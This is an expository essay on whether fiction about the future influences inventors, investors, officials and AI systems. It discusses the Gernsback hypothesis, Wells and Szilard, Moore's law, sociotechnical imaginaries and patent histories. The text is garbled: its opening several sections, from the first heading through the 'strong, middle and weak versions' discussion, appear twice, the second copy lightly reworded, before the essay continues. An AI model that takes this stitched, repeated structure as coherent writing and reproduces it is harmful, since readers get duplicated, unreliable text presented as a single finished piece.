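# Does fiction about the future shape what people expect and build?

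## What does it mean to say that fiction shapes the future?

Fiction about the future includes novels, films, series, games and online videos that depict technologies or societies that do not exist yet. Science fiction is the largest part of it. Many writers and engineers, and some company founders, believe that such stories help bring about the future, because people go on to build, fund, fear or regulate what they first met in a story. The modern form of this claim is about a century old, and it is harder to test than it looks.

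A story that anticipates an invention may not have influenced it, and radar is an example. In 1911 the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback began to serialise his novel *Ralph 124C 41+*, set in the year 2660. In one episode the hero uses a pulsed wave to find the position and speed of an enemy's spacecraft, which is roughly what radar does. Robert Watson-Watt, the British engineer who usually gets the credit for building radar, was astonished when somebody later showed him the story, and he afterwards generously called Gernsback the real inventor. But he had not read the story before then, so he could not have taken the idea from reading it.

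Hugo Gernsback wanted his stories to produce inventions. He held dozens of patents and made his living from radio and from magazines for electrical hobbyists. In 1926 he founded *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine to print only science fiction, with the slogan "Extravagant Fiction Today: Cold Fact Tomorrow" over his editorials. According to *Imagining technology* (Turney, 2013), a review of the evidence for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Gernsback expected the magazine's predictions to come true partly because young readers would take up science and make them come true. The idea that science fiction leads inventors to make the devices it describes is now called the Gernsback hypothesis.

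An inventor who gets a patent must publish how the device works, in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and in return gets an exclusive right to it for about twenty years. Gernsback thought that a good science fiction story also disclosed an invention and that its author deserved a similar reward. *The Patent Law Origins of Science Fiction* (Hrdy and Brean, 2024) describes the scheme he put to the US Congress in 1952. An author could file for a "Provisional Patent" on an imagined device, would have an extra thirty years to show that it worked, and could then get an ordinary patent lasting another twenty. Hrdy and Brean think the scheme half-baked and probably self-serving. An author who had solved none of the practical problems could sue the people who had, half a century later. If Gernsback had been able to file for radar under such a rule in 1911, his claim would have lasted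 into the 1940s, when armies were already using radar, and he might have claimed payment from engineers who had taken nothing from him.

### Prediction and influence

The scheme would have rewarded authors for being early, which is prediction rather than influence. A story influences a technology if, without the story, the technology would have come later, differently or not at all. Nobody can observe the counterfactual in which the story never existed.

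People often make counterfactual claims about fiction, usually without noticing. The British novelist Arthur C. Clarke believed that he and his colleagues had brought space flight nearer "by decades" by writing about it. He claimed less for the communication satellite, the example that admirers of science fiction cite most often. Bassett, Steinmueller and Voss (2013), in *Better Made Up*, a second report for Nesta, record his joke that his 1945 proposal had advanced the satellite by about fifteen minutes. Most opinions about fiction's influence fall between these two estimates. The satellite is also an imperfect example of that influence, because Clarke proposed it in an article, not a story, although he thought that a colleague's stories about a relay station in orbit around Venus might have influenced him. The article's own effect is uncertain too. A US Navy reserve officer noticed it and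 wrote an internal memo in favour of a manned space station, but this is evidence only of influence on a memo.

Fiction can influence technology without predicting it accurately. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) is close to the opposite of the radar case, in which a good prediction had no visible influence. The novel popularised the word "cyberspace" and describes a network that users enter with all their senses. Gibson has cheerfully admitted that this network is nothing like the internet, but hackers, programmers and virtual-reality researchers read the novel, and Turney notes that designers of software and hardware took inspiration from Gibson's term.

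### From a story to a technology

For a story to shape the future, it has to reach someone and change what that person expects or wants. That change then has to alter a decision, and the decision has to alter a technology or a policy. If any step fails, the story has not shaped the future by that path. Gernsback's story describing radar never reached Watson-Watt, so it failed at the first step.

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" dropped from aeroplanes in *The World Set Free* (1914), and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. *Between science and science fiction* (Korenič Tratnik, 2026) quotes Szilard's recollection that the book made a very great impression on him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". The story had reached him but had so far changed little. In September 1933, in London, he read a newspaper report in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford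 dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". That report was the immediate prompt for his idea of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others.

Wells matters more to what Szilard did next. Szilard patented the idea and then tried to keep the patent secret. He later wrote that he understood what a chain reaction would mean, and "I knew because I had read HG Wells", a line from his memoir quoted in the BBC's *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?* Szilard is naming a story as a reason for a particular decision. He also sent passages of the novel to people who might pay for his experiments. Still, Turney finds it hard to believe that there would have been no nuclear weapons without Wells, and that seems right, since other physicists were close behind.

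The probabilities along such a chain multiply. If a story has an even chance of passing each of the four links, given that it passed the one before, it passes all four about one time in sixteen, and the real odds are surely much worse. A film with a hundred million viewers can still shape the future, because it needs to influence only a few viewers in the right jobs, but a novel that hardly anyone in the relevant field has read is unlikely to.

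### Strong, middle and weak versions

People who say that fiction shapes the future may mean different things, and they often support one claim with evidence for another.

The strong version holds that stories determine which technologies exist. To support it, one would have to show that nobody would have developed a particular technology without the story, which is difficult. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that "multiples", discoveries that several people make independently, are the normal case in science. If he was right, then removing an inventor inspired by a story usually wouldn't prevent the invention, because someone else would develop it.

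In the middle version, the technology arrives anyway, but the story changes its timing, form, name or regulation. Wells, for example, gave the atomic bomb its name. *Science fiction in UK Advanced Air Mobility innovation* (Mason-Wilkes, 2026) includes a more recent example from British firms that work on drones and flying taxis. Mason-Wilkes interviewed 22 people between August 2023 and August 2024 and made five site visits. At one start-up, an executive showed him a rounded prototype ringed with fins and said its design drew on *The Jetsons*, the American cartoon about a family in a future of flying cars. The executive had news footage from Ukraine in mind and wanted a machine that did not look military. The firm would presumably have built some drone without the cartoon, but this one would have looked different. The sample was not representative, so the study does not show how often this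 happens. The middle version needs evidence like the executive's account, in which someone made a specific choice at a known time and can identify both the story and the alternative.

The weak version of the claim is only that stories inspire careers and supply vocabulary. Letters, memoirs and surveys are enough to support it, and there are plenty of them. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard sent H. G. Wells a fan letter, and Hermann Oberth, who taught Wernher von Braun, was inspired by Jules Verne. I doubt that anyone seriously disputes this version. But it doesn't establish that fiction changes how a field develops, because the field might have progressed at much the same pace without any one enthusiast.

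## What does it mean to say that fiction shapes the future?

Fiction about the future includes novels, films, series, games and online videos that depict technologies or societies that do not exist yet. Science fiction is the largest part of it. Many writers and engineers, and some company founders, believe these stories help bring about the future because people go on to build, fund, fear or regulate what they first encountered in a story. The modern form of this claim is about a century old, and it is hard to test.

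A story can describe an invention before it exists without influencing the person who builds it, as happened with radar. In 1911 the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback began to serialise his novel *Ralph 124C 41+*, set in the year 2660. In one episode the hero uses a pulsed wave to find the position and speed of an enemy's spacecraft, which is roughly what radar does. Robert Watson-Watt, the British engineer who usually gets the credit for building radar, was astonished when somebody later showed him the story, and he called Gernsback the real inventor. But he had not read it when he built radar, so he could not have taken the idea from it.

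The Gernsback hypothesis is the idea that science fiction leads inventors to make the devices it describes. It is named after Hugo Gernsback, who made his living from radio and magazines for electrical hobbyists and held dozens of patents. In 1926 he founded *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine to print only science fiction. The slogan over his editorials was "Extravagant Fiction Today: Cold Fact Tomorrow". In *Imagining technology*, a review of the evidence for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Turney (2013) recounts that Gernsback expected the magazine's predictions to come true partly because young readers would take up science and fulfil them.

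Gernsback concluded from this that a science fiction story could disclose an invention, as a patent does, and that its author deserved a similar reward. A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to a device for about twenty years in return for publishing how it works, in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. *The Patent Law Origins of Science Fiction* (Hrdy and Brean, 2024) describes the scheme he proposed to the US Congress in 1952. An author could file for a "Provisional Patent" on an imagined device, would have an extra thirty years to show that it worked, and could then get an ordinary patent lasting another twenty. Hrdy and Brean think the scheme half-baked and probably self-serving. An author who had solved none of the practical problems could sue the people who had, half a century after filing. Under such a rule, a filing from 1911 would have remained valid into the 1940s,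 when armies were already using radar, and Gernsback might have claimed payment from engineers who had taken nothing from him.

### Prediction and influence

The scheme would have rewarded authors for being early, which is prediction rather than influence. A story influences a technology if the technology would have come later, differently or not at all without the story. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the story had never existed.

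People often make counterfactual claims about fiction without noticing. The British novelist Arthur C. Clarke believed that he and his colleagues had brought space flight nearer "by decades" by writing about it. He was more modest about the communication satellite, one of the examples that admirers of science fiction cite most often. *Better Made Up* (Bassett, Steinmueller and Voss, 2013), a second report for Nesta, records his joke that his 1945 proposal had advanced the satellite by about fifteen minutes. Most opinions about fiction's influence fall between these two estimates.

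The communications satellite is also a less clear example of fiction shaping the future than its fame suggests. Clarke proposed it in an article, not a story, although he thought a colleague's stories about a relay station orbiting Venus might have influenced him. The article's own influence is uncertain too. A US Navy reserve officer noticed it and wrote an internal memo in favour of a manned space station, but this is evidence only of influence on the memo.

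Fiction about the future can be influential without being accurate. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) popularised the word "cyberspace" and describes a network that users enter with all their senses. Gibson has admitted that this network is nothing like the internet. Hackers, programmers and virtual-reality researchers read the novel anyway, and Turney notes that software and hardware designers drew inspiration from the term.

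### From a story to a technology

For a story to shape the future, it has to reach somebody and change what that person expects or wants. That change has to alter a decision, and the decision has to alter a technology or a policy. If any step fails, the story has not shaped the future by that path. Gernsback's radar story failed at the first step because it never reached Watson-Watt.

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" dropped from aeroplanes in *The World Set Free* (1914), and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. Korenič Tratnik (2026), in *Between science and science fiction*, quotes Szilard's recollection that the book made a very great impression on him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". At that point, the novel had changed little. In September 1933, in London, Szilard read a newspaper report in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed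 atomic energy as "moonshine". That report was the immediate prompt for his idea of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others.

Wells matters more to what Szilard did next. Szilard patented the idea but did not want the patent to become public. He wrote that he understood what a chain reaction would mean: "I knew because I had read HG Wells" (quoted in the BBC's *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?*). Here a reader names a story as a reason for a particular decision. He also sent passages of the novel to potential funders of his experiments. This does not show that Wells altered the weapon. Turney finds it hard to believe that there would have been no nuclear weapons without Wells, and that seems right, since other people discovered uranium fission, which Szilard learned of in early 1939.

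The probabilities along such a chain multiply. If a story has an even chance of getting through each link, given that it got through the one before, it gets through all four about one time in sixteen, and the real odds are surely much worse. A film with a hundred million viewers can still have an effect at very low odds, because it needs to influence only a few viewers in the right jobs, but a novel that hardly anyone in the relevant field has read needs much better odds.

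### Strong, middle and weak versions

People who say that fiction shapes the future may mean different things, and they often support one claim with evidence for another.

The strong version of the claim is that stories determine which technologies exist. Supporting it would take an example of a technology that nobody would have developed without the story, which is hard to establish because it means showing that no one else was heading the same way. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that "multiples", discoveries that several people make independently, are the normal case in science. If he was right, then when a story inspires an inventor, someone else would usually have produced the same invention anyway.

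In the middle version, the technology arrives anyway but the story alters its timing, form, name or regulation. Wells gave the atomic bomb its name. A more recent example comes from *Science fiction in UK Advanced Air Mobility innovation* (Mason-Wilkes, 2026), a study of British firms that work on drones and flying taxis. Mason-Wilkes interviewed 22 people between August 2023 and August 2024 and made five site visits. At one start-up, an executive showed him a rounded prototype ringed with fins and said its design drew on *The Jetsons*, the American cartoon about a family in a future of flying cars. The executive had the war in Ukraine in mind and wanted a machine that did not look military. Without the cartoon, the firm would presumably still have built an aircraft, but it would have looked different. The sample was not representative, so the study doesn't show how often this happens. But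 it does provide the kind of evidence the middle version needs, in which someone who made a specific choice at a known time can identify both the story and the alternative.

The weak version of the claim is only that stories inspire careers and supply vocabulary. Letters, memoirs and surveys are enough to support it, and there are plenty of them. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard sent H. G. Wells a fan letter, and Hermann Oberth, the mentor of Wernher von Braun, took inspiration from Jules Verne. Hardly anyone disputes this version, but it proves less than its defenders hope, because a field that loses one enthusiast may progress at much the same pace.

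### Whom a story might influence

The people fiction influences need not be inventors. Szilard's possible backers also read Wells, or at least the passages he sent them. Inventors and backers leave different kinds of evidence of this influence.

| Group | What a story might change | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | The idea for a device, or the choice of career | Patents, notebooks, letters, interviews |
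| Investors and company founders | Which products get money, and what they look like | Speeches, product names, spending |
| The public | Hopes, fears, willingness to buy or accept | Surveys, experiments with audiences |
| Officials | Laws, budgets, priorities | Hearings, memos, records of meetings |
| AI systems | Behaviour that a model picks up from text | Comparisons of models with different training text |

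AI systems are the newest group that fiction can influence. A language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, some of it fiction about machines, so a story can now reach a technology without a human reader in between. For AI systems and the public, researchers can come close to testing what would have happened without the fiction. They can train one copy of a model with a set of stories and another without them, or show a film to only half of an audience. They can't run such clean experiments on inventors, founders and officials, so research on those groups is mostly historical reconstruction.

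### Rival explanations

When a device resembles an earlier story, influence is one possible reason. Reverse causation, a common cause and selective memory are the standing alternatives.

Reverse causation means that real science shaped the fiction. Wells took the central idea of *The World Set Free* from a 1909 book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, to whom he dedicated the novel. This is partly why the novel looks prophetic about physics, and a historian who starts with the novel will give Wells credit that belongs to Soddy. The fiction can still influence science in turn. Here the ideas went from Soddy to Wells and then to Szilard, which is why some writers speak of a feedback loop.

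A story and a device have a common cause when something produces both and neither influences the other. Wells was not the only writer to imagine such weapons. George Griffith's novel *The Lord of Labour* (1911) has explosives made of radium and helium, and both men were writing when radioactivity was news. Turney makes a similar point about flight. People watched birds long before they built aeroplanes, and it seems odd to say that every old tale of a flying man predicted the airliner when both grew out of the same wish to fly.

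Merton thought that discoveries come when possibilities are "in the air". Bassett and colleagues reply that science fiction is part of the air scientists breathe. This is plausible but very hard to check, because if all scientists have been exposed to science fiction, there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

Selectively remembering successful predictions is the simplest of the three. The consultancy PwC's *Using science fiction to explore business innovation* states that science fiction "has consistently predicted future technologies". It supports this with flip phones, tablets, smartwatches and other items from *Star Trek*, but leaves out the transporter and the warp drive. Calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too, and nobody seems to have done so. *To Boldly Know* (American Scientist, 2019), an essay that urges scientists to take science fiction seriously,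 reports finding no comprehensive study of how often the genre's predictions succeed.

Inventors also have selective memories. *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds*, Mehnert's 2026 introduction to a journal issue on the subject, repeats the well-known story that Martin Cooper, who led the team behind the first mobile phone, took Captain Kirk's communicator as his goal. But Cooper said in a 2015 interview that he had gone along with this story without really believing it. Turney points out that Cooper was already working on hand-held police radios, and suspects that the communicator mostly helped him explain his idea to others.

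### Believers and doubters

Few people who have studied the question closely take an extreme position. Turney considers most causal claims overstated, in both directions, but still concludes that science fiction has done a fair job of encouraging some technologies, such as space flight, and a poor job of warning people off others. Bassett and colleagues call direct transmission from a story to an invention the exception, and emphasize slower, mutual influence. The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin thought that predicting the future was not a fiction writer's job, because writers can report only what they have seen and heard. Her objection is to prediction, so it leaves open whether fiction influences what readers build.

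The current debate is largely about technology founders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the word "her" during a presentation of ChatGPT in May 2024, a reference to the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant. The post doesn't show whether the film influenced the product or was only useful for advertising it. In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) criticise Altman, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk for borrowing science fiction's gadgets and discarding its social criticism. Mahmud Farooque, of Arizona State University, is more critical of the writers. In a 2026 editorial he describes a genre that moved from entertainment to advocacy and propaganda "without accountability".

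The best-known version of the complaint about founders is a 2021 joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, a device from a novel whose author meant it as a warning. Mason-Wilkes recognised this attitude in some of the British engineers he interviewed, who asked how they could build what a film had shown and mostly didn't ask whether anyone should. He also met a manager who had watched *Blade Runner*, did not want to live in a world like that, and so helped design a less intrusive aircraft.

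## By what routes could a story affect what gets built?

The most direct route is an inventor who meets a device in a story and then builds it. Bassett and colleagues think this is rare. In the other, slower routes that scholars have proposed, a vision of the future changes how a whole group of people spends its money and time, and the technology changes as a result. Most of this work comes from sociology and concerns forecasts, promises and national plans. It discusses novels and films only occasionally, so it gives limited support to the claim that fiction shapes the future.

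Much of the thinking on this question builds on the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Robert Merton named in 1948. His example was a bank run. Depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. People respond to their interpretation of a situation, and their responses have real consequences whether or not the interpretation was right. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) applies this idea to the arrival of AI. Economic sociologists have a related idea, performativity, that a theory or an index can help create the reality it describes.

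### How a promise becomes a requirement

Technological expectations are shared statements about what a technology will be able to do. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines them as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities" and treats them as both a cause and a consequence of technical work.

The best-known mechanism in this field is an older one. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argued that people convert promises into requirements, an idea Van Lente later developed with Arie Rip. Researchers who want money say that their technique will deliver something valuable. If enough people accept this, the promise appears in funding programmes and company plans, and somebody becomes responsible for delivering it. Rivals join in because they can't tell whether the promise is sound, and staying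 out might hurt them more than a wasted project would. The money and effort make success more likely, and each partial result supports the next round of promises. One of Van Lente's examples is the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

Promises also help people to coordinate. Joly and Le Renard (2021), writing about genetics and nuclear energy, argue that promises make a new technology look necessary or highly desirable, align the expectations of many parties, and so set development on a particular path.

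If this account is right, money and staff should move once a promise is widely shared but before the technology improves, and some people who privately doubt the promise should join anyway. It would count against the account if a technology improved just as fast where nobody had made the promise, or if expectations rose only after good results, since they would then reflect progress rather than cause it.

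Many promises fail. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, write that "the past is littered with failed futures" and insist on separating how people represent the future from what then happens. Their case is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Hopes for a convenient supply of organs ran into disputes over immune rejection and over animal diseases that might infect the recipients. Such failures don't refute the theory, which doesn't hold that promises always come true, but they do mean that a promise is a better guide to where effort will go than to what the effort will produce. Brown and Michael also warn that people tend to revise their memory of what they expected to fit how things turned out. Interviews with people who succeeded are therefore weak evidence that a promise was self-fulfilling, and documents from the time are much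 better.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist who co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and later Intel, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon but also raises the chance that a flaw ruins the chip, so beyond some number the cost per component starts to rise. Moore plotted five points, saw that the number that minimized cost had been doubling every year, and forecast that it would grow from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975.

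The forecast was quite accurate. In 1975 Moore lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, which means a 32-fold increase over a decade instead of a thousandfold one. People now call both forecasts Moore's law.

A chip maker cannot keep to such a schedule alone. It needs other companies to have new materials and manufacturing equipment ready at the right time, and these take years to develop. According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Intel was in this position, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily throughout the industry. They also established national and later international "roadmaps", which set the direction and pace of work for everyone. Each supplier that works to the common schedule makes it more realistic for the others. This is an unusually clear case of a promise becoming a requirement, and it lasted. According to the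 Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2017), chips with 30 billion transistors still complied with Moore's 1975 prediction.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the law was self-fulfilling from the start. Mollick's history *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) shows that it looks like one accurate prediction partly because Moore and others kept changing it as the industry changed. When Moore drew his 1975 graph, he left out the chips of 1965 to 1968 because none of them came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Two years later his partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without mentioning the omission, and readers saw twenty years of smooth growth. Moore also had inside knowledge in 1965, since the last of his five data points was a product that Fairchild had not yet released.

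Mollick's most serious objection is that competition played a critical part in keeping up the pace, which became steady around the time chip makers standardised their products and foreign competitors entered the market. Firms under that pressure might have improved their chips just as quickly if Moore had never published anything. In Mollick's view, the doubling time that eventually stuck, about 26 months, was a label people attached to the trend afterwards.

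Mollick and Lécuyer disagree about Moore's intentions. Mollick reports Moore's recollection that in 1975 nobody was planning a business around the forecast, but Lécuyer holds that Moore designed the law to help sell microchips and outcompete other firms. Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers, which are probably a better guide than Moore's memory. They could both be right about the law's effect, though, because the industry roadmaps date from the 1990s. The forecast seems to have mostly described the trend in its early years and helped set the pace later. Nobody can observe how much slower progress would have been without it, either.

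Moore's law, a forecast, had force because it gave a number and a date, and because a company that fell behind it could lose customers to one that kept up. Stories don't set a schedule that companies must compete to meet.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Some visions of the future are broad and have no deadline. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for such visions in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They argued that the American government presented itself as the regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while the South Korean government saw nuclear power as a means of national development. The two countries then responded very differently to nuclear accidents and anti-nuclear protest. In 2015, Jasanoff defined these imaginaries more fully as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized,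 and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think they can reach through science and technology.

The mechanism works through institutions. A group adopts a vision of the good society that depends on some technology. Ministries, regulators and companies write the vision into laws, budgets and plans, and officials who never chose it then carry it out as part of their jobs. Projects that fit the vision seem like common sense, so people have to justify only the ones that don't.

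*The Compulsory Imaginary*, a 2026 study of essays about artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks), defines an imaginary as a vision that people hold in common and expectations as the specific claims that build and sustain it. The essays contain both, describing a future for civilisation and making technical predictions that help make it credible. The study also uses Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" for a future that the people closest to a technology set out with authority, while also defining which futures count as possible.

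If imaginaries matter, two countries with access to the same technology should treat it differently, in ways we could predict from their older visions. If countries with very different visions ended up with the same policies, that would count against the theory. Research on AI policy doesn't fit this prediction neatly. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) summarises two relevant studies. Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all of them present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found competing imaginaries on questions as basic as whether law can guide technology at all.

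Researchers find one imaginary where four rival governments agree and several where respondents to a single consultation disagree. The concept's main weakness is that it is broad enough to fit almost any outcome, and a researcher who knows the outcome can usually describe a vision that would have led to it. Researchers can address this by saying beforehand who holds the vision, which institution acts on it, and what that institution would refuse to do because of it. Jasanoff and Kim's nuclear comparison comes closer to this standard than most, since accidents and protests tested both governments after they had taken their positions.

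Fiction has a modest place in this theory. Jasanoff calls science fiction a "repository" of sociotechnical imaginaries, which means that a historian can find a society's visions in its stories, but not necessarily that the stories created them.

### Stories as a common reference

Fiction helps people discuss things that do not exist yet. An engineer who wants to build a new kind of interface can write a long specification, or can name a film that everyone in the room has seen. The film gives them roughly the same picture, so they can argue about which parts to keep. Investors and customers often know the film too, so the reference also works outside the firm. Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, calls such stories "a kind of collective shorthand" in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (Issues in Science and Technology).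 Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert cite a similar argument by Jens Schröter, that the language of science fiction lets researchers reach people without scientific training, including those who fund them.

A story can coordinate people who neither believe it nor like it, as long as they know that the others know it. We would therefore expect engineers to refer to famous works more often than to good or accurate ones, and to do so most where strangers have to reach agreement, as in pitches and product launches. People who use the same reference sometimes have different things in mind, which counts against this route. Bassett and colleagues point out that readers take parts of a story and leave the rest. People can mention the gesture-controlled screens in the film *Minority Report* without evoking its rather bleak plot, whereas references to the surveillance in George Orwell's *1984* still mostly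 evoke the mood of the book. Even when a shared reference helps people agree, the particular story may make little difference, because another well-known film might have served as well.

Scientists also change the fiction that they use. Colin Milburn, who studies science and literature at the University of California, Davis, compared them in 2010 to fans who make "mods", their own modified versions of a video game. He described three ways of doing it, which the design studio Near Future Laboratory's *The Future is a Mod* also discusses:

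- A blueprint mod takes one specific element of a story and tries to make it real. The usual example is Linden Lab, the company behind the virtual world Second Life, and Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.
- A supplementary mod starts from something appealing but technically impossible and replaces it with an alternative that science allows.
- A speculative mod leaves devices aside and uses the story to discuss what a technology might lead to.

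The American physicist Gerald Feinberg arguably belongs under the supplementary heading. According to Milburn's *Ahead of Time*, Feinberg recalled that he began to think about faster-than-light particles after reading "Beep", a 1954 story by James Blish about messages that travel backwards in time. Ordinary matter cannot accelerate past the speed of light, so Feinberg considered particles that would always move faster than light, which he named tachyons. Nobody has detected one, so the story influenced theoretical physics but nothing that anyone built.

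Milburn classifies these mods but doesn't estimate how often they occur. The classification is useful because each type should leave different evidence. A device built as a blueprint mod should share details with the story that the engineering did not require. A supplementary mod should serve the same purpose as the fictional technology but work differently, which makes the story's influence much harder to tell from coincidence. A speculative mod may leave only reports and conference papers.

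### The Nesta theory of influence

Bassett and colleagues tried to build a theory for fiction in particular, describing influence as translation. An idea starts in a story, a designer turns it into a drawing or prototype, someone may turn that into a product, and the product gives another writer a new idea. At each step people adapt the idea to a new purpose, so something bad in the novel may be attractive by the time a company sells it. The researchers doubt that anyone can fully separate fiction's influence on products from products' influence on fiction.

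Bassett and colleagues think fiction much more often gives people a way to describe work already under way than a device to build. For example, people call research on stealth materials an invisibility cloak, after the one in the Harry Potter books. Some scientists also take stories more literally than the writers intended, and explore as a real possibility something included only to make the fictional world convincing. Bassett and colleagues suggest robotic surgeons as an example.

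In their theory, influence also "has a history", meaning that the route changes over time. In the late 1930s and 1940s science fiction had a small readership that prided itself on knowing the science, and several leading writers, such as Isaac Asimov and Hal Clement, had scientific training. A story could pass almost directly from one technically minded person to another. By the 1960s film and television had brought a much larger, less specialised audience, so a story was more likely to work through public expectations. In the 1990s, they suggest, cyberpunk, the style of science fiction that grew up around Gibson's *Neuromancer*, to some extent set goals for people in Silicon Valley. If they are right, evidence from one period is a poor guide to another.

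The theory is sensible but hard to test. To support it, the researchers built a database of 280 fictional objects and used some of them, such as the electronic book, to trace how ideas moved between stories and technology. They say the database established that a relationship exists. It probably does, but reverse causation or a common cause would also produce one. In *Innovation via Science Fiction*, a review written soon after the work came out, the historian Patrick McCray found the general theory reasonable and in places obvious, but was disappointed that the researchers never gave "specific and well-grounded cases" of fiction and innovation productively affecting each other.

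### Fiction, forecasts and advertising

People in this debate often cite the German sociologist Jens Beckert's argument about "fictional expectations" in the economy. He argues that investors in a new technology can't calculate the odds of success because nothing quite like it has happened before, so they imagine a future and act as if it will arrive, and the stories that persuade them influence where they invest. If Beckert is right, investment should rise and fall with the credibility of the story even when the technical facts haven't changed, and most of all where uncertainty is greatest. Evidence that investors usually decide on other grounds and add the story later to justify the decision would count against him.

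A business plan or an economic model is a "fictional" expectation in Beckert's sense, which doesn't require anyone to have written a novel. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces extends the idea to technology with the term "sociotechnical fictions", and distinguishes these from literary and cinematic fiction because they exist within science and technology. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert give nuclear fusion and artificial general intelligence as examples. The word "fiction" can mislead here, since a statement that people treat as fact before the evidence is in may still turn out to be true.

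These authors think that such statements have more force than stories because they appear in white papers, research programmes and investment documents, where readers take them as information. Viewers don't take the interface in *Minority Report* at face value, because they know it comes from a film. Engineers who cite it in a design discussion are using it to communicate, and a company that writes it into a prototype or a research roadmap is committing to it. So evidence that "fictions" in Beckert's or Belsunces's sense drive investment is not evidence that novels and films do, and some of the bolder claims about storytellers depend on treating the two as the same.

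All these theories agree that visions of the future have effects in the present, but they differ over which visions do. Oomen, Hoffman and Hajer (2022) take up that question in *Techniques of futuring*, asking which social practices allow particular imagined futures to influence events. The evidence so far is stronger for promises and forecasts than for fiction. Moore's law had its effect without a story, and Van Lente's account of promises doesn't depend on one. When Jeff Bezos presented Amazon's plan for delivery drones in 2013, he said, "I know this looks like science fiction. It's not." The fiction made the plan easy to picture, but competitors and regulators had something to react to because the head of a large company was promising a service.

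The best case for fiction is that it influences people early. Bassett and colleagues think it lets people entertain an idea before anyone is in a position to promise it, and McCray, who is otherwise critical of them, found the same thing in his research on advocates of radical technologies. Other proposed routes are more specific, such as a film that shows a technology working, which David Kirby calls a diegetic prototype, or a story that changes its audience's attitudes (narrative persuasion). McCray adds that popular visions can push alternatives aside. If everyone imagines a future of self-driving cars, he suggests, high-speed rail and other public transport may get less attention. But the people who sell cars also want everyone to imagine that future, and we can't use any of these theories to separate the effect of films from that of advertising.

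## Do inventors get their ideas from fiction?

Inventors are a good group for testing the Gernsback hypothesis because their patent applications contain dated descriptions of their devices, which anyone can search for traces of a story.

Hrdy and Brean, the legal scholars who described Gernsback's patent scheme, believe inventors sometimes get ideas from fiction. They don't think anyone can measure how often, because the evidence is vast and scattered and much of it is unavailable. Researchers can look for examples by comparing the dates of stories and patents, finding patents that formally cite a story or mention one in passing, or checking what inventors have said about their work.

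### Comparing dates

The easiest way to look for fiction's influence on inventors is to find a device in a story and a similar one in a later patent. In 1894 the American millionaire John Jacob Astor published *A Journey in Other Worlds*, a novel set in 2000, in which trains run on a magnetic railway with magnets fifty miles apart. As a car passes each magnet its charge reverses, so that the magnet behind pushes it and the next one pulls it. Alfred Zehden applied for an American patent on a magnetically driven train in 1902 and received it in 1905.

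Zehden's train works differently from Astor's. Its windings carry a three-phase current that creates a moving magnetic field, which induces currents in a metal armature and pushes it along. Many engineers were experimenting with railways, motors and electromagnets at the time, and Zehden didn't need a novel to think of combining them, so the match in dates shows only that Astor had the idea early.

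People still trace inventions to fiction on the ground that the fiction came first. In March 2015 the US patent office's newsletter for independent inventors traced automatic overhead doors, patented in 1967 and 1969, to H. G. Wells's *The Sleeper Wakes* of 1899. Researchers do the same. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a study of how research on human-computer interaction refers to science fiction, opens with products that supposedly originated in fiction. It cites the *Star Trek* communicator as an example because it came before the mobile phone.

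Gernsback's favourite example of fiction's importance was radar. Watson-Watt had not read his story, and the idea was older than the story. The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer received patents in 1905 and 1906 on the "Telemobiloscope", which used reflected electrical waves to find the direction and distance of ships and trains. Judging by dates alone, one would conclude that Gernsback got the idea from Hülsmeyer. Lee de Forest, the radio inventor and a great admirer of Gernsback, wrote to him in 1944 that probably none of the people who worked on such radio waves in the 1930s had read his story.

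Patent history fits Merton's view that several people usually make the same discovery independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in February 1876. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that inventions with only one independent inventor are extraordinarily rare. Hrdy and Brean accept that some matches between fiction and patents must arise because a writer and an engineer responded to the same developments.

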